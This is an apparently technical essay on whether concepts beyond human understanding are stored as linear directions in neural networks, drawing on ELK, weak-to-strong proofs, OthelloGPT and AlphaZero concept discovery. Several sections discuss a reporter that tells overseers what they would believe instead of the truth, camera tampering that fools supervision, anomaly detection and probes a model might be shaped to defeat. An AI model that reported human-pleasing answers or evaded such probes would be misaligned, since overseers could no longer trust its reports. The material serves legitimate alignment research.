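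A complexity penalty now compares the length of c with the length of the human model. This comparison is complicated because both models describe the same world, so knowing one shortens the description of the other. Christiano finds it plausible that the human simulator would be shorter, but he is not very confident in the argument.

The map c also discards whatever the person has no concept for. If the AI system tracks bacteria and the person has never heard of them, c drops the bacteria, and illness seems random to them. Christiano tentatively thinks people can often live with this, because events they don't understand only cause trouble through consequences they do understand. On this view, a supervisor might not need a concept for every danger if the model translates the consequences correctly. This would not help with a task whose target is the missing concept itself.

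### What follows if the translator is a single direction

For a yes-or-no question, the formal version has a consequence that Christiano does not draw. The direct translator's probability of "yes" is

Σ P′(s′ | ω) · a(s′),

where the sum runs over all histories s′, and a(s′) is 1 if the answer in the translated history c(s′) is "yes" and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted sum of the predictor's own probabilities. If a layer listed the probability of every history, every yes-or-no question that c can translate would therefore have a direction. No layer could hold such a list, since a predictor with only 30 on–off nodes already has about 1.07 billion combinations of values. A real layer holds a few thousand numbers, and to assume linear availability is to assume that those numbers happen to include the right summary.

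This suggests an argument that connects the proofs of weak-to-strong improvement with the diamond:

1. A proof that assumes linear availability assumes a direct translator that consists of a single weight vector.
2. Such a translator is about as simple as a translator can be.
3. The counterexample to the complexity penalty therefore does not arise for that concept.
4. What remains is to choose the right vector.

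If the argument works, linear availability removes one of the main obstacles in the report, at least for concepts that have a direction. Each step of the argument needs qualification.

### The translation may happen inside the network

The report sharply separates the predictor, which works out what is going on, from the reporter, which translates. This distinction is harder to make in a deep network, because every layer transforms the output of the layer before it. If a direction for "the diamond is in the room" exists halfway through, the earlier layers have already done the translation, and the weight vector only reads the result. The proofs assume that pre-training has already done this hard part, which it would have to do for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's question.

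Realizability also asks for slightly more than a translator, because a direct translator gives only the model's own estimate, which may be wrong.

Pre-training might give a model the information that determines a concept without representing the concept as a direction. To show how much a translator depends on the details of the predictor, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that detects a diamond by testing whether its 38th and 187th nodes are equal. If each node is either on or off, no weighted sum of the two can perform this test, for the same reason that "black disc" has no direction in OthelloGPT. An extra node that switches on when the two are equal would give the concept a direction. Two predictors can therefore hold the same information and make identical forecasts even though the concept is linearly available in only one of them.

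The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which responds to 197 proposals from early 2022, gives a more general reason for doubt. Some entrants suggested that the reporter read a small, fixed set of activations for each question. The reply describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. Where it stores a particular fact might depend on which other facts it identified first, in which case no fixed set of activations would always contain that fact.

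A weight vector is also fixed in advance, but it is less vulnerable to this objection because it can cover the whole layer. Suppose the list has 20 slots and the model encodes a claim the same way in each. If some weights give 1 for "the diamond is gone" and 0 for every other claim, repeating them across all 20 slots will detect the claim in any slot.

Another reply in the same document raises a more serious objection. A predictor might describe the world in sentences, where inserting "not" changes the sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning. If "not" has its own activation, this is the "black disc" problem again, and no direction could give the answer unless an earlier layer had combined "not" with the rest of the sentence.

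The Alignment Research Center offered these predictors as possibilities and did not claim that real networks work this way. But the first step of the argument only describes what the proofs assume and gives no reason to expect those assumptions to hold.

### How simple a weight vector is

A linear translator for a layer with 10,000 activations has 10,001 parameters, counting the constant. By comparison, fully connecting that layer to another of the same width takes 100 million weights. The translator can be this small because the predictor, a much larger network, computes its inputs. This doesn't weaken the argument, since the complexity penalty applies only to the reporter and the predictor exists in any case.

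A weight vector can still grow with the predictor. Suppose the predictor divides space into cells and has a node for each cell that is 1 if the center of the diamond lies there and 0 otherwise. Weights of 1 for every cell inside the vault and 0 for every cell outside it give a perfect linear translator for "the diamond is in the vault". If the vault measures 4 by 3 by 3 meters, cells 10 centimeters wide require 36,000 weights of 1, and cells 1 centimeter wide require 36 million. The human simulator uses only the video, so its size doesn't change as the cells shrink. If they keep shrinking, a penalty that counts weights will eventually favor the human simulator even though the translator is linear.

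A penalty on the shortest description of the weights would not have this problem, because "1 inside these walls and 0 outside" is equally short at any resolution. But the weights that a probe learns from examples may not follow such a rule. The difference matters little in networks whose layers are narrow relative to the network's total size, but it matters a great deal in the report's worst case, where the predictor may be arbitrarily large.

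Given suitable nodes, a weighted sum over the cells could measure how much carbon is in the room, but it could not count the people there, because a person is a particular arrangement of atoms and the sum treats each cell separately. For the question in Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a linear translator exists only if the predictor already computes which atoms form people.

Each vector also works for only one question. The report's goal is a reporter that can answer questions in ordinary language, and answering a thousand questions would require a thousand vectors and labels for each. The report also considers reporters that answer a single question, and the argument from linear availability applies most directly to these.

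### A worst case and an assumed good case

The counterexample to the complexity penalty describes a predictor whose translator is enormous. Assuming that concepts are linearly available in a layer of moderate width rules out that predictor, because a linear translator would then be small. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one, because they fear that methods suited to human-level systems could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and no time to replace them. The proofs of weak-to-strong improvement assume a favorable condition and derive what follows. These results are compatible, since the counterexample shows that a simple translator might not exist and the proofs describe what training can achieve if one does. Only evidence from trained networks can show how often each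 situation occurs.

The complexity penalty would not work even without the counterexample. The report can treat the human simulator as large because it has to include a complete human model. But if the strong model already represents people's mistaken beliefs along a direction, the direct translator and the human simulator are both vectors of 10,001 numbers, so a penalty on length wouldn't favor either one.

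Looking in earlier layers might not separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's computation, because the human simulator needs the finished video and the direct translator does not. Their counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera to always show the diamond in place, and will then steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will steal it. In a layered network, a direction for what people will believe could therefore appear in an earlier layer than any direction for what is true.

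Much of the original problem therefore remains in the final step of the argument, choosing the right vector. Linear availability narrows the search from all possible reporters to the directions in one layer, but that layer may contain both of the reporters that need to be told apart.

### Later work at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center has since moved away from looking for a translator. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, November 2022) sets the goal of distinguishing cases where the diamond "actually" stays in the vault from cases where it only appears to. It proposes explaining why the model's outputs normally look safe, then flagging any input for which they look safe for an unusual reason. This method would flag a thief's screen because the screen produces the usual picture in an unusual way. It doesn't require locating "diamond" in the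 predictor, so it would not depend on linear availability.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) still includes this idea among the center's plans, but concentrates on estimating, without random trials, how often a model would behave catastrophically. The center expects that a full explanation of a neural network could be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human", so an algorithm would have to read it. This is compatible with a short translator for one concept, because an explanation of everything a network does could run to billions of numbers even if the answer to one question can be read from a single direction in its activations.

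The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* challenges probing more directly. In this 2026 post, a researcher who stresses that he doesn't speak for the whole organization says he thinks it would be "completely infeasible" to extract from a finished model all the facts that it has learned and people have not. His reason is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer of its code learns more than its inputs and outputs reveal. He therefore wants to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms. He thinks probes need this kind of monitoring to withstand a model shaped to defeat them.

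A linear probe examines the finished model, so the cryptographic argument limits what probes can guarantee. But that argument concerns the worst case and the extraction of every fact, and ordinary training is not designed to scramble anything. A particular concept could have an easily read direction in a model even if other concepts cannot be extracted from it at all.

The same post describes anomaly detection as mostly set aside for now, because nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. The Alignment Research Center's recent results concern simpler objects. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of wide networks with random weights without running them. These networks are untrained, so they contain no learned concepts for a translator to find.

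## Why a network might, or might not, store such a concept as a direction

The proofs of weak-to-strong improvement assume that the target concept lies along a direction, but the Alignment Research Center's examples show that it might not. Many researchers expect that it usually will, because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature is any property of the input that a network registers, such as whether a text is in French. The main arguments for the hypothesis cover features that the network uses for its own task or that show up in the words it predicts, and a concept beyond a supervisor's understanding may not be either kind.

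### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis goes back to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. In some of them, subtracting "king" from "queen" gives nearly the same list as subtracting "man" from "woman", which suggests a direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and these papers often mean different things by it. In the strong version, every feature that a network uses is a direction, so one counterexample refutes it. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, but it also gives no reason to expect a direction for any particular concept.

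Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, at a given layer of a given model and for inputs x from a given distribution. If h(x) is the list of activations and y(x) the feature's correct value, the feature is linearly represented when some weights W and constant b satisfy

E[ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

where ℓ measures the error and ε is the error allowed. With squared error and ε = 0, this is the realizability condition for a linear student. In this form, the hypothesis restates the assumption in the proofs and can't serve as an argument for it. Any argument has to come from how networks compute or how they learn.

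### How later layers read activations

A typical layer computes weighted sums of the incoming activations and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, quote an argument by Elhage and colleagues that builds on this. If one layer stores a feature as a direction, a single neuron in the next layer can detect it, whereas a feature stored in another form takes extra steps to extract. Since a network has a limited number of layers, training should favor directions for the features that later layers need.

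This argument applies only to features that help with the training task, but people don't need to have a word for them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a language model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so helps it predict the next token. Detecting a flaw that nobody has named could also help with prediction if the flaw affects the training text, such as crash reports from the programs that contain it. If the flaw doesn't affect the training text, detecting it doesn't help the model predict that text.

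Even a useful concept may not need its own direction. A model might use two facts separately and never need their product, as with x1x2 in the earlier example.

The layer also needs room. Networks can store more features than they have activations by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose that the activations are the sum of z_j·a_j over all features j, where z_j is the strength of feature j and a_j its direction. A probe with weights b_i, meant to read feature i, then gives the score

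z_1(b_i·a_1) + z_2(b_i·a_2) + … + z_m(b_i·a_m).

Every other active feature interferes with the reading. If 50 features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, the total error stays below 0.1 as long as every interference term is below 0.002.

Garg and colleagues prove that when at most k of m features are active at once, the number of activations needed to read them linearly grows roughly as k² log m. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the layer, so lack of room is unlikely to exclude one obscure concept. But doubling k roughly quadruples the activations needed for linear reading, while it only about doubles them for a nonlinear method, which needs about k log(m/k). If an input involves very many features at once, as a long program might, the network could therefore add some of them along directions and still leave no linear probe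 able to recover them accurately.

### Derivations from next-word prediction

Another argument starts from the last step of a language model. The model turns a text x into a list of activations λ(x) at its last layer and has a list of weights γ(y) for each word y. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is a weighted sum of the activations.

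Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that if the differences in weights between words that differ in only one concept are parallel for all such pairs, one direction gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor. Suppose the words' weights are γ(king) = (3, 0), γ(queen) = (3, 1), γ(man) = (1, 0) and γ(woman) = (1, 2). The differences are (0, 1) and (0, 2). For a text with the vector λ = (0.5, 2), the dot products of λ with these differences give log-odds of 2 for "queen" over "king" and 4 for "woman" over "man", so the direction (0, 1) gives both up to a positive factor.

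This result assumes the differences are parallel. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to explain why they are in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their model of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each next word, and the preceding text fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

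Suppose a model has learned the same odds for gender in every context that leaves gender open, regardless of the other concepts. Then the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" has the same dot product with each context's activations as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man", so the two differences are identical within the space those contexts span. This condition holds when the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is often too strict for language.

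Their second argument uses contexts that fully determine the concept, so the probability of the wrong word should be zero. The exponential formula only approaches zero as the products λ·γ grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified part of the training problem, that gradient descent makes the differences for all pairs grow in the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between these differences was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In LLaMA-2, the alignment was weaker but still visible.

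Both papers assume that the next word reveals the value of the concept. If two situations differ only in a concept that never affects the next word, their output weights are the same, so the difference between them is zero and the derivation gives no direction. Jiang and colleagues also found linear structure in simulations with missing contexts and with fewer dimensions than concepts, but each concept could still be read from the output. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal, but these are still properties of the output.

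The derivation may give the wrong direction for a concept that people have words for but can't judge. For example, the direction derived from "safe" and "unsafe" gives the log-odds that one word rather than the other follows "This program is". If reviewers routinely call programs with timing leaks safe, a model that predicts their text well will favor "safe" for those programs. The direction then corresponds to the human simulator, and the derivation gives no reason to expect a second direction for whether the programs are actually safe.

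The derivations also apply only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues note that linear structure in experiments is usually clearest in the middle of a network, and they consider the reason an open problem. This may be because the last layer at a given token only has to predict the next token, while the middle layers also pass information to later tokens. The difference matters for Charikar and colleagues' theorem when the student retrains only its last layer, because a concept could be linearly available halfway through the network but not in the representation that the retrained layer uses.

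The weights of a trained model are also partly arbitrary. Park and colleagues point out that multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A, and every λ(x) by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all probabilities unchanged. A direction w in the first model becomes Aw in the second and gives the same scores, so linear availability doesn't change. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a more general result that, under certain conditions, such a linear property holds either in all models that give the same probabilities or in none. The matrix argument covers only the last layer, so it doesn't rule out the Alignment Research Center's pair of predictors, which differ in an intermediate node.

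Some of the evidence for this theory is also weaker than it looked. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the right angles between concepts that Park and colleagues report appear almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Other evidence suggests that concepts rarely expressed in text are less likely to be linear. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and colleagues in which a linear map could turn a model's representation of a country into that of its capital, but no such map worked for companies and their chief executives. Linear maps tended to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training text. This is only a correlation, and it concerns relations rather than yes-or-no concepts.

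### A board that no transcript describes

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT on 20 million lists of random legal moves, such as "A4". The lists don't describe the board or mention discs, colors or rules. After training, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network could not have been reciting games from memory.

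When Li and colleagues probed for "black", "white" and "empty" squares, probes with an extra layer did far better than linear ones. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

The linear probes' modest accuracy is weak evidence that they could detect color. About 53% of the squares in this data were empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of the others would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time. Li and colleagues' best linear probe reached 79.6%, so most of this accuracy could come from telling empty squares from occupied ones.

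The linear probes succeeded once Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine" and "yours". As before, let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t.

A white disc on White's turn, for example, has m = 1 and t = −1, so c = −1. Since t² = 1, m = c × t also holds, so neither concept is more complicated than the other. In a network that stored colors as directions, "mine" would look nonlinear.

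The rules explain why the network uses "mine". A legal move traps the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. This rule is the same on every turn when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", but stating it in terms of color requires separate versions for Black and White. We can therefore use the argument about later layers to predict correctly which of the two concepts has a direction, but only if we already know what those layers compute.

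The result also extends beyond one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar board features.

OthelloGPT shows that a network can develop directions for things its training data never state, if doing so helps it predict the data. It also shows that a concept can look nonlinear because of the terms people use for it, since a linear probe could not learn to tell "black" from "white" even though every label was correct. A supervisor's concept of "safe" might likewise be a product of two features that a model stores separately. Nanda and colleagues could confirm their new labels because they knew the true state of every board, but a supervisor who lacks correct answers could not check a proposed relabelling this way.

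### Features that need more than one direction

Some counterexamples remain after relabelling. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Two of them, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A position on the circle takes two coordinates, so a single direction can't represent it.

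Whether this is a problem for a supervisor depends on the question. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle and Monday's direction gives Monday a score of 1, its two neighbors score 0.62 and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. No direction in the circle's plane picks out "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because a straight line can only cut off days that are next to each other. Even "Monday" fails the stricter test of realizability under squared error, because no weighted sum of the two coordinates equals 1 for Monday and 0 for the other six days.

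*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the circle as compatible with linearity because it lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear object. This defends a broader version of the hypothesis, but the proofs need a weighted sum that gives the answer. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) changes the weekday while keeping the text fixed, to test whether activations that seem to fall between two weekdays reflect movement around the circle or only the effect of the surrounding text. Lee and colleagues' other counterexamples include spirals for the numbers in addition problems and for the elements of the periodic table.

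*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme case. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, were trained to memorize and repeat sequences. The smallest networks stored items at different magnitudes. Similarly, if the digits 3, 7 and 2 are stored as the number 372, the middle digit can be recovered, but not by a linear function of the number.

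Networks with 48 or 64 hidden units used only this method, while those with 128 or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position. This fits Garg and colleagues' result that linear reading requires more dimensions. It suggests that large models have less need for nonlinear methods, although these networks performed a much simpler task than judging code.

### Judgments that take many steps

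A network can't store an answer it has not computed. Before it produces each token, it runs a fixed number of layers, one after another. Suppose that a program passes a password through 1,000 functions, and a reviewer asks whether the last function publishes it. If each layer could follow only one call, a model with 100 layers would get through only the first 100 calls, and no activation would hold the answer.

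Sometimes the network can take a shortcut. It could first work out where each function sends its data, then where two calls in a row lead, then four, doubling the distance each time. Ten doublings would cover 1,024 calls. OthelloGPT shows that networks find ways around such limits. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game. The network has eight layers and still represents most boards correctly. However, its accuracy falls near the end of the game, where it often finds the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether it struggles with these boards or no longer needs to compute them. Computer scientists also suspect that some tasks have no such shortcut.

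A language model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. The answer may then have a direction at the end of the reasoning even if it had none at the end of the question. For the proofs, the input therefore has to include the reasoning, and the student's representation has to come from a token after it. A probe at the end of the program would miss the concept. If the written steps contain an error, the activations that follow may hold the wrong answer.

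### Properties that no algorithm can decide

According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, no algorithm can correctly identify it in every program. For example, suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program ever prints a stored password. One could take any harmless program, add an instruction to print the password once it finishes, and use the algorithm to determine whether the original program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. A neural network is also an algorithm, so no layer can have a direction that gives the correct answer for all programs.

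Rice's theorem is less limiting when the range of inputs is restricted. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million lines, so in principle a table could list the right answer for each one. Nobody has the resources to build such a table, but the theorem doesn't concern resource limits. A model may also be right about nearly every program that people write, because people tend to write programs whose behavior can be understood.

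In practice, then, a strong model will hold at most an estimate of whether a program is safe, which weakens the guarantee in the proofs. Suppose that safe programs have the value 1 and unsafe ones −1, and that the model assigns 95% probability to its verdict on every program and is right 95% of the time. Its best estimate is then 0.9 or −0.9, and its mean squared error is 0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 1.9² = 0.19. If a linear student can do no better than this, ε is 0.19, and the theorem guarantees that the student will improve on its supervisor only when the misfit exceeds 4ε, or 0.76. The student may still improve when the misfit is smaller.

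### What a probe's accuracy shows

Researchers usually test for linear availability by training a probe, and a probe can succeed for several reasons unrelated to how a network stores a concept. The simplest is that it has enough weights to fit anything. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how many ways of labelling N inputs "yes" or "no" a linear probe can fit perfectly. For d activations, a threshold, and inputs that don't happen to line up, the number is

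2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three activations, a probe can fit all 16 labellings of 4 inputs, 128 of the 256 labellings of 8, and only 2,320 of the roughly one million labellings of 20. With 4,096 activations, it can fit any labels on 4,097 inputs, even if someone chose them by tossing a coin.

Perfect accuracy on a few thousand training examples therefore shows nothing, and researchers have to test probes on new inputs. By the same count, almost no labelling of a billion programs would be linear in a layer of this size by chance, so if a direction works on all of them, there must be a reason.

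New inputs don't solve the problem if they share superficial features with the old ones. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks with random word labels, which can reveal this. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 92% on the control would have a selectivity of only 5 points. For code, a comparable control could give each software library a random label, to test how much a probe for "safe" could gain by recognizing libraries.

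In Li and colleagues' tests, linear probes on an OthelloGPT with random weights had error rates of 27–29%, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Training the network lowered the probes' error rate only to about 20%. Much of what the probes read from the trained network was information about the moves that even random weights preserve.

In January 2024, Sam Marks reported a more surprising problem in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. When a language model has directions for two features a and b, linear probes can often also read their XOR, which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. This happened even when the model had no apparent use for the XOR. If a and b are 1 for true and 0 for false, no weighted sum of them gives their XOR, just as no weighted sum of "mine" and the turn gives "black", so the network must store something beyond a and b.

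It may do so by accident. Suppose that one neuron responds only when a and b are both true. Then

XOR = a + b − 2 × (a AND b),

so the XOR has a direction even if no later layer uses it. A comment on the post suggests that such combinations arise naturally when a network computes many features with the same neurons. Accidents of this kind can't cover everything, because 20 features have more than a million possible XORs of two or more features. OthelloGPT is also an exception. Some of its attention heads, which pass information between positions, attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so the network evidently tracks whose turn it is. Yet linear probes still can't read color well.

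These accidental directions may make a concept that combines two of the model's features linearly available to a supervisor, even though training never favored it. But a probe can also learn the wrong combination. Suppose that a is "unsafe" and b is "long", and that the reviewer can label only short programs. On those programs b is always 0, so a and the XOR of a and b are identical, and the labels fit both directions equally well. On long programs the XOR is the opposite of a, so a probe that learned it would call every unsafe program safe and every safe one unsafe. Probes might usually avoid this mistake if activations vary more along basic features than along their combinations, but Marks notes that it isn't obvious why they would.

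Changing the activations can show whether the model uses a direction. Nanda and colleagues pushed OthelloGPT's activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 to 0.1, so the network uses this direction to choose its moves. The proofs of weak-to-strong improvement don't require the model to use the direction, because the student learns its own weights on the activations. But if a supervisor needs a direction to work on programs too long to check, it could help that the model uses it. Training tends to keep a direction accurate on those programs if the model relies on it there, whereas a direction the model doesn't use may stop working without affecting the model's behavior.

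## Evidence from game-playing networks

Board games are the best place to test whether networks store superhuman concepts as directions. Unlike verdicts on a million-line program, chess moves lead to wins and losses, so researchers can measure a chess program's strength without asking a person to judge its moves. They usually use the Elo rating, which is based on results against other rated players. Chess programs have outplayed the best people since the late 1990s, and centuries of recorded games and chess writing show which concepts people already have.

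AlphaZero is especially useful because it was trained without human games, so it can't have picked up human concepts from its training data, as a language model can. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move, a search runs the network repeatedly to explore possible lines of play. Researchers look for directions in the network, and they can use the search to judge which lines are better.

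### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) first looked for familiar concepts. They took positions from 100,000 human games and labelled them automatically, for example by whether the player to move has two bishops. Some labels came from the formulas that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate a position. The researchers then trained linear probes on every layer of AlphaZero's network at many stages of its training.

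Probes generally did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so their later success reflects what AlphaZero had learned. Accuracy rose quickly for many concepts after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Across the network's 20 layers, accuracy usually levelled off by about the tenth. A network can therefore develop directions for human concepts without human data.

Some human concepts became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations as it improved. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict during training and then harder again. Late in training, Stockfish's measure of material (the total value of each side's pieces) became harder to predict from the later layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the concepts they tested mainly describe the earlier layers. They also extracted patterns from the activations without using labels, and could not explain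 most of those in later layers.

One probe was trained to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. Its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish's formula did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. The formula doesn't need to account for this because Stockfish's search plays exchanges out separately. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little by itself. If so, the probe's scores for these positions were probably more accurate than the labels it was trained on, as we would hope from the proofs of weak-to-strong improvement. But these 12 extreme cases don't show that the probe was more accurate overall.

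### Directions found without human labels

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. To decide where to look, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. They then computed the rank of each layer's activations (the number of independent directions they span). Layer 19, the last before the network splits into one part for moves and another for the result, has 16,384 activations. Their rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. The raw inputs had almost the same rank for both sets, 728 and 730.

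Schut and colleagues take the difference in rank as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games lack. However, new combinations of familiar features can also raise the rank, and AlphaZero may simply reach combinations that grandmasters rarely do. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each of two features and a third that responds when both are present. Games that show the features only separately produce the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which span two dimensions. Games that also combine them add (1, 1, 1), so the activations span three dimensions, although the inputs span two in both cases.

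To find specific directions, they kept only positions in which the final AlphaZero and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. They hoped that such positions would involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late. For each one, the search supplied a preferred line of play and some clearly worse ones. Let z⁺(t) be the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻(t) those after t moves of a worse line. The method looks for the weights v that

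minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t.

The method finds the weights with the smallest total that score the preferred line at least as high as the worse one at every step. Minimizing the total tends to set most weights to zero. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best answer. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the inequalities.

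Suppose the preferred line's activations exceed the other line's by (1, 0, 2) after one move and by (2, −1, 1) after two. Weights of zero would satisfy the inequalities as written, so the example also requires a lead of at least 1. The solution is (⅓, 0, ⅓), which gives a lead of exactly 1 after each move and gives the second activation no weight.

The method needs no human labels because AlphaZero's search determines which line is better. But one position gives at most a few dozen inequalities to constrain 16,384 weights, so some vector will almost always fit. The fit therefore means little unless the vector also works in other positions.

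Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. They collected more positions in which the same vector favored AlphaZero's preferred line. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's moves on some of the positions. If the vector captures a general idea, the student should also improve on the rest. They report that this test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

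In the reported examples, students learned much more from a concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes over a small set of the concept's positions, they reached a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Part of the gain was general, because these students also improved on random positions.

The other filter was novelty. Let u₁, …, u_k be the k main directions in the activations from a set of games. The filter measures how closely a weighted sum of them can reproduce v, first with the directions from grandmasters' games and then with those from AlphaZero's:

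novelty = (error with grandmasters' directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions).

A concept passed only if this was positive for every k tested. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both tests. This is a lenient test of novelty, since the vectors came from AlphaZero's games. It also compares AlphaZero with what grandmasters play, and grandmasters may understand ideas they rarely use.

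### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The final test was whether people could learn the concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave each worked on three or four concepts. They spent two hours solving a set of puzzles, an hour studying AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and two hours solving a new set. Each set had about four puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written reasoning was not wrong.

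| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

By concept, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. If every score changed by a whole number of puzzles, then eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85 have a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This would still be unlikely by chance if the results for the 13 concepts were independent, but they came from only four players.

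The protocol in Schut and colleagues' preprint has no control group. The players may have done better on the second set because they had learned to expect strange moves, rather than because they had learned the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the journal version, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped settle the question. The experiments with student networks included such a comparison, so the evidence that these directions capture something specific is stronger for networks than for people.

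The grandmasters may have learned more than some of their errors suggest. In the second test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

### What a search among directions can show

Schut and colleagues define a concept as something that a vector in AlphaZero's activations can represent. They call linearity a strong assumption and acknowledge that they may miss concepts stored in other ways. Their results suggest that some knowledge beyond what grandmasters normally use is represented as directions in AlphaZero's activations. They can't show what share of its knowledge is represented this way, because the method searches only for directions. The 97.6% of candidates that failed the teachability test don't help estimate this share, since they were all directions too.

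The inequalities are also a weaker condition than linear availability, because they only compare lines that start from the same position and don't require one threshold to work across positions. For example, the preferred and worse lines might score 5 and 4 in one position and −2 and −3 in another. Both inequalities hold, but no single threshold separates the preferred lines from the worse ones, because the worse line in the first position scores higher than the preferred line in the second. A supervisor therefore couldn't tell from the score whether a concept was present in a single position.

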